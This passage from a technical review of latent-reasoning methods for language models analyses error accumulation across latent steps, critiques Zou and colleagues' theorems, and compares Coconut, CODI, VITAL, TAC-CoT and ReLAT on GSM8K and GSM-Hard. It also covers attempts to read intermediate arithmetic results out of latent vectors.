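Here h\*_M is the vector the model would have produced without noise. L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two inputs. The fraction is the sum 1 + L² + L⁴ + …, with one term per step, because each step adds new noise and stretches the noise from earlier steps. When L is 1, the sum is M. The table shows the squared error after M steps as a multiple of the squared error from a single step.

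| L | 6 steps | 25 steps | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 25.0 | none |
| 1.2 | 18.0 | about 20,700 | none |

Whether the error keeps growing therefore depends on L, which Zou and colleagues don't estimate for GPT-2. If L is below 1, the error levels off, and a long chain is hardly worse than a short one. In the appendix, they assume that the latent states settle towards a fixed point or stay in a bounded region, and their plots show successive states moving closer together. The plots fit a step that shrinks distances (L below 1) better than one that stretches them.

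The theorem also states the formula as an equality, but the proof derives only an upper bound. L describes the worst case, so a typical error may grow much less. GPT-2's final normalisation limits the error further. Two latent vectors of the average length, 24.4, can't be more than 48.8 apart, so exponential growth would soon have to stop.

The theory also treats each latent step as a function of the previous vector alone, whereas in Coconut each step can attend to the question and to every earlier thought. The 5 in the spoons problem therefore stays available as an exact token, and only the 3 is at risk of error. But attention also lets earlier errors reach a later step by more than one route, so it could help or harm.

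Coconut's latent steps are deterministic. The errors that matter in practice are mistakes in what the model has learned to compute, and these are already part of h\*_M, so a chain can be wrong even without noise.

### Certainty and the decision margin

To explain why some steps resist noise better than others, Zou and colleagues define the Symbolic Index as the probability of the most likely token:

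I = maxᵤ p(u | h, x)

They define the decision margin Δ as the difference in score between the most likely token and the runner-up. Under softmax, this equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. All the other tokens together have a probability of 1 − I, so the runner-up can't have more than that, and

Δ ≥ log(I / (1 − I))

An index of 0.99 guarantees a margin of at least 4.6, and an index of 0.6 guarantees at least 0.4. Zou and colleagues then infer a small margin from a low index, which doesn't follow. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 and 700 others have 0.001 each. The margin is log 300, or 5.7, which is more than an index of 0.99 guarantees. The margin isn't a complete measure of robustness either, because noise could lift any of the 700 other tokens to the top. It also matters only once the model starts to write, because the model doesn't choose a token during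 latent steps.

Their trade-off theorem is meant to show that certainty comes at the expense of exploration. They take an ideal explorer to be one that gives each of B valid next steps the same probability, 1/B, and they measure how far the model's distribution p is from this uniform distribution q:

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ (1/B) · log((1/B) / pᵢ)

According to the theorem, this divergence is at least

log B + I log I + (1 − I) log((1 − I) / (B − 1))

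With 1,000 options and a top probability of 0.5, the theorem's lower bound on the divergence is 2.76. But the divergence is only 0.69 if the other 999 options share the remaining probability equally, so the theorem is false as printed. The printed formula is the correct minimum for the opposite direction, KL(p‖q). The appendix derivation ends with a different formula, which correctly gives 0.69. Both formulas rise with the top probability, so the general claim still holds, but it means little more than that a concentrated distribution is not uniform.

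A companion theorem states that latent reasoning keeps exploring, but it has a more serious problem. Its proof caps the top probability below 1 and concludes that the divergence from uniform has a fixed upper limit. If three options have probabilities near 0.6, 0.4 and zero, the top probability is well below 1, but the divergence grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero.

A uniform distribution isn't obviously ideal either. In the question about Tom, a model that had searched ahead from the terpus would give more weight to the brimpus than to the dead ends.

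### The curriculum theorem

Zou and colleagues also claim to prove that latent reasoning needs a curriculum. They assume that a model trained without one learns from latent states that reflect shortcuts, and that its success rate then stays below an ideal model's however much data it has. The proof is one constructed example with three possible latent states. Only one of them leads to the right answer, but the training data contain only the shortcut state, so the trained model produces it.

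An example like this shows only that training without a curriculum can fail. It also assumes that such training amounts to copying bad latent states, which is the point in dispute. Coconut learns from errors in the text after the thoughts, which can change the thoughts themselves, and it never copies recorded states. CODI shows that training without a curriculum can work, since it takes all six latent steps from the start of training and nearly matches written reasoning with GPT-2. It differs from Coconut without a curriculum in that its training uses the written steps.

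### Small noise in GPT-2

The experiments in the same paper add Gaussian noise to two versions of GPT-2 and measure what share of their accuracy remains. The noise goes into the last hidden state before the output head in the written version, and into the vector at each of six latent steps in the Coconut version. As the noise increased, the written version's accuracy on GSM8K stayed flat at first and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's began to fall almost immediately.

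This is the pattern expected from the reset, and it is better evidence than tests with heavy noise, which can stop a model from producing any valid answer. But the noise enters the two versions in different places. In the written version it can only change a token, because later positions never attend to the last layer's output. The comparison therefore shows how the two loops respond to added noise, but not that such errors cause Coconut's ordinary mistakes.

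Zou and colleagues model the remaining share of accuracy as

A(σ) = Φ(Δ / (√C · σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C measures how strongly the noise affects the scores. For any positive margin, the curve starts flat and then falls. They attribute Coconut's immediate decline to a margin of about zero, but with Δ = 0 the formula gives 0.5 at every noise level, not a gradual fall. A mixture of questions with different margins would explain the decline better.

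Coconut kept more of its accuracy on ProsQA than on GSM8K. Zou and colleagues conclude that exploratory tasks tolerate imprecise vectors. The shortcut on ProsQA is a simpler explanation, since noise in the thoughts does little harm if the answer doesn't depend on them.

They also report that Coconut's Symbolic Index stays between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K and below 0.6 on ProsQA, but each range comes from a single question (for GSM8K, the problem about the ducks' eggs). The noise tests used 330 problems from GSM8K and 300 from ProsQA, with one random seed. The GSM8K model was trained on the original 7,473 problems instead of the enlarged set.

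### The same model with and without a reset

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. Each problem is a network of variables. Some variables have given values, and the model has to work out the others by addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. For example, multiplying variables with values 22 and 8 gives 176, which leaves 15. A solution counts as correct only if every value is right.

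The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on networks of up to 32 variables and tested them on up to 128. In each round, their latent model applies the same block of layers and has to work out one more level of the network. Training compares the values after every round with the correct ones. In one version, the vectors pass unchanged from round to round. In another, the model reduces each vector to its most likely symbols, such as a variable name and a value, after every round and looks up fresh embeddings for them.

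The version without the reset solved larger networks than a model that wrote out its steps, but its accuracy slowly declined as the networks grew. The reset considerably improved accuracy on large networks. When some values were also deliberately corrupted during training, the model learned to repair mistakes and solved nearly all problems at every size.

Altabaa and colleagues attribute the slow decline to accumulating noise. The comparison supports this explanation, because the two latent versions were designed to differ only in the reset. But it also shows that writing tokens doesn't guarantee reliable long chains, since the model that wrote them was almost perfect up to 32 variables and failed soon after about 40. The decline without a reset also appeared when the model ran for more rounds than in training, whereas Coconut always takes the number of steps it trained with.

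*SCOPE* (2026), which uses a language model to plan mathematical proofs, reports that values are lost much faster. With a model of 135 million parameters, values passed as raw hidden states were readable only 1% to 6% of the time after more than two steps. *SCOPE* therefore has a separate program compute the state and return it to the model at every step.

A reset helps only if the model uses the result. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) proposes turning latent states into discrete tokens, partly to limit the build-up of errors. *CALR* (2026) tested a model of this kind and measured an accuracy of 0.53 with its latent tokens and 0.51 without them. In the same study, a continuous model's accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when the researchers removed its latent vectors, but only to 0.42 when they replaced them with vectors from another problem. The continuous model needed vectors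 in those positions, but they did not have to come from the problem it was solving.

### When a latent chain should fail

If the argument about exactness is right, a latent chain should lose to a written one when four conditions hold together:

- A later step needs an exact value.
- Several steps depend on one another.
- No shortcut leads from the question to the answer.
- The model doesn't return to tokens before it answers.

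ProsQA doesn't meet all four conditions. Its chains are exact and have several dependent links, but a trained GPT-2 can answer the questions without the latent steps. So Coconut's high score on ProsQA is consistent with the argument but doesn't test it.

GSM8K comes closer, and both Coconut and CODI score below written reasoning on it with Llama, but lost precision isn't the only possible reason. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained models that could answer directly, with written steps or with latent steps, so all three modes learned from the same data. With Coconut's training, direct and latent answers were within a point of each other on GSM8K, while written steps scored 19 points higher than latent ones with GPT-2 and 29 points higher with Llama. Since the latent steps added nothing, these models hadn't learned to compute with them,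 and the gap can't be due to a value that drifted from one step to the next. With CODI's training, latent steps scored 5.9 points higher than direct answers with GPT-2 but 2.4 points lower with Llama.

GSM-Hard should separate the two explanations, because it makes the numbers longer without changing the steps, but the results conflict. In Shen and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.2-1B, CODI kept a smaller share of the accuracy of written reasoning on GSM-Hard than on GSM8K, as the argument predicts. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, reproduced CODI on the same model and found that it kept a larger share on GSM-Hard, 80% compared with 75%. Some of GSM-Hard's answers are also wrong. Zhou and colleagues print a question in which Marie pays $3,299,286 for a meal, milk, apples at $1.3299286 each and pizzas at $8.3299286 each. The dataset's answer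 is about 388,147 pizzas, but the prices in the question give about 396,072. The dataset's answer fits apples at $1.50 and pizzas at $8.50, so someone evidently replaced "50" with "3299286" throughout the text, including in the cents. A model that kept every value exact would be marked wrong on this question.

Latent-SFT's reported 3-point win over written reasoning on GSM8K depends on a weak written baseline, so it is not a clear counterexample, even though all four conditions seem to hold.

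Its mixtures may also provide part of a reset. If "3" has a weight of 0.99 and "4" has 0.01, an error of 0.5 in the difference between their scores changes the weight of "3" by less than 0.01, so the next input barely changes. If the two weights are equal, the same error changes them to 0.62 and 0.38. A mixture therefore suppresses small errors only when the model is nearly certain. Latent-SFT trains on spread-out targets, which should weaken this protection, but nobody has measured how much remains.

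### Writing only the parts that must be exact

Two methods from November 2026 change the last condition by returning to tokens in the middle of a latent chain. VITAL, by Zhou and colleagues, trains the model to write about a fifth of the tokens in each step and replace each run of other tokens with one latent step. A separate model chooses which tokens to keep by estimating their importance, and numbers are more common among the kept tokens than in the full text. A small network then learns when to write a token and when to feed back the hidden state.

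With Llama-3.2-1B, VITAL scores 44.2% on GSM8K, or 46.0% after reinforcement learning, compared with 33.2% for Coconut and 49.4% for written steps. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the small-noise test on this model, VITAL lost less accuracy than Coconut.

Accuracy depends on which tokens the model writes. With Qwen3-1.7B, keeping the most important tokens gave 64.1% on GSM8K, random ones 62.8% and the least important ones 59.2%, slightly below Coconut's 60.2%. On GSM-Hard the three versions scored 30.1%, 28.2% and 25.1%. These results fit the idea that accuracy depends mostly on a few exact values, though each score comes from one run. CODI's released Llama model scores 55.6% on GSM8K without writing any such values, so writing them isn't the only way to raise accuracy.

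The other method, *TAC-CoT* (Do, Bae and colleagues, 2026), combines CODI's training with a calculator. The model takes three latent steps and then either answers or writes a calculation. For the spoons problem it could write 21/7, receive 3 from the calculator, take three more latent steps and write 5\*3. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.2-1B, trained on solutions in full sentences.

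| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | 55.4 | 12.9 |
| Written steps | 55.1 | 12.4 |
| Written steps with calculator | 58.2 | 35.7 |
| TAC-CoT without calculator | 61.9 | 14.3 |
| TAC-CoT with calculator | 65.1 | 39.3 |

On GSM8K, TAC-CoT with a calculator scores 7 points higher than written reasoning with a calculator and needs fewer than half as many passes through the model. But most of what it leaves out is the sentences around the calculations. It still writes out the calculations, which are all that a chain of bare equations contains.

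On GSM-Hard, a model that writes out its steps without a calculator does no better than CODI, and adding a calculator nearly triples its score. Most of the errors must therefore be arithmetic mistakes, which writing out the steps does not prevent. For long numbers, a small model gains far more from having a program do each calculation than from writing down the result itself.

### Reconstructing the question as a check

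If a rule can't check a latent vector, another possibility is to test whether the vector still contains the problem. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, do this in a method called ReLAT, published in June 2026. For each new question, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and produces 16 latent vectors, each a mixture of token embeddings.
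2. The same model tries to reproduce the question from these vectors alone.
3. The software measures the error and adjusts a small set of added LoRA weights to reduce it.
4. After 16 rounds of this, the adjusted model reads the original question again and writes its answer. The software then discards the adjustments.

If Q is the question, with tokens q₁, q₂ and so on, and Z is the list of latent vectors, the loss is

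L = −Σₖ log p(qₖ | Z, q₁, …, qₖ₋₁)

A low loss means that the vectors preserve the question, but it doesn't show whether they contain the intermediate results. In the spoons problem, vectors that merely copied "seven spoons cost $21" would have a low loss, although they contain no reasoning. Vectors that held only the 3 and the 5 would be enough to finish the problem, but their loss would be high because they lack the 21 and the 7. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct reasoning.

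The model writes the final answer from the question rather than from the latent vectors, using the adjusted weights. ReLAT is therefore better described as brief extra training on each question than as a check that accepts or rejects a chain.

ReLAT seems to help as extra training. With Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7% with LatentMAS to 73.3%, or from 17 correct answers out of 30 to 22. Reconstructing the question without going through latent vectors helped less, giving 50.0% on AIME 2025 compared with 63.3% for ReLAT. But the size of the gain depends on the learning rate. The 73.3% comes from the best of four rates on the same 30 problems, and the two nearest rates gave 60.0% and 63.3%. ReLAT also took 1,168 seconds per problem, compared with 434 for the model alone.

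### Reading the steps from outside

If every equation in a written arithmetic solution is correct and the equations match the question, the answer is right, even if the model reached it some other way. To check a latent chain, someone first has to recover the equations from the vectors and then show that the model used them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover intermediate results from Coconut and CODI. They applied the output head to each latent vector, kept the ten most probable tokens, and searched them for the numbers in a known correct solution. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. With Coconut on GPT-2, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 were the most probable tokens at three different positions, matching 10\*3=30, 5\*8=40 and 30+40=70.

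On GSM8K, they found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the problems that a model answered correctly, and for 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. These figures allow the inputs to each calculation to come from the question. Without those inputs from the question, the rate for correctly answered problems was 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and 8% to 17% for the other three models, which mostly encode results and not the numbers that produced them. They found solutions from unrelated problems in 2% to 8% of cases, so the matches aren't due to chance.

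They also developed a check that doesn't require a known solution. The software takes the most probable whole number at a latent position as the result of a step and looks for a calculation that would produce it. Then it changes an input in the question and reruns the model. In the spoons problem, raising the price from $21 to $28 should change the 3 to a 4. The software makes three such changes for each step.

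This method is the closest so far to symbolic verification of latent steps. For Coconut on GPT-2, 93% of correct answers had a full solution in which every step passed at least one of the method's three tests. The figure was 84% when each step had to pass two tests and 67% when it had to pass all three. Wrong answers had a verified solution less often, by up to 62 percentage points, so the lack of one could warn that an answer is wrong.

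The check is still much weaker than running a calculator on written equations. It needs the model itself and several extra runs, and it works only when every number is a single token and appears just once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to limit it to 460 problems, and the long numbers in GSM-Hard would rule out many more. The check also reads each vector as its most probable number, but the model passes on the full vector, so a reader may see a correct 3 when the next step receives something slightly different.

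Dilgren and Wiegreffe stress that finding a solution in the vectors doesn't prove that the model used it. Tests that change the vectors provide some of the missing evidence. When Aswal and colleagues corrupted the question but restored the thoughts from the original question, models often recovered the right answer on arithmetic but hardly ever on graph problems. The arithmetic thoughts evidently carry information that the model uses, though this test doesn't identify which numbers matter.

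The vectors may become harder to read as models change. The Llama version of Coconut yielded verified solutions up to 49 percentage points less often than the GPT-2 version, while CODI's two versions differed by at most 8 points. Both methods also learn from written solutions, which probably encourages vectors that resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that reading vectors through the vocabulary may fail for models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, without written steps.
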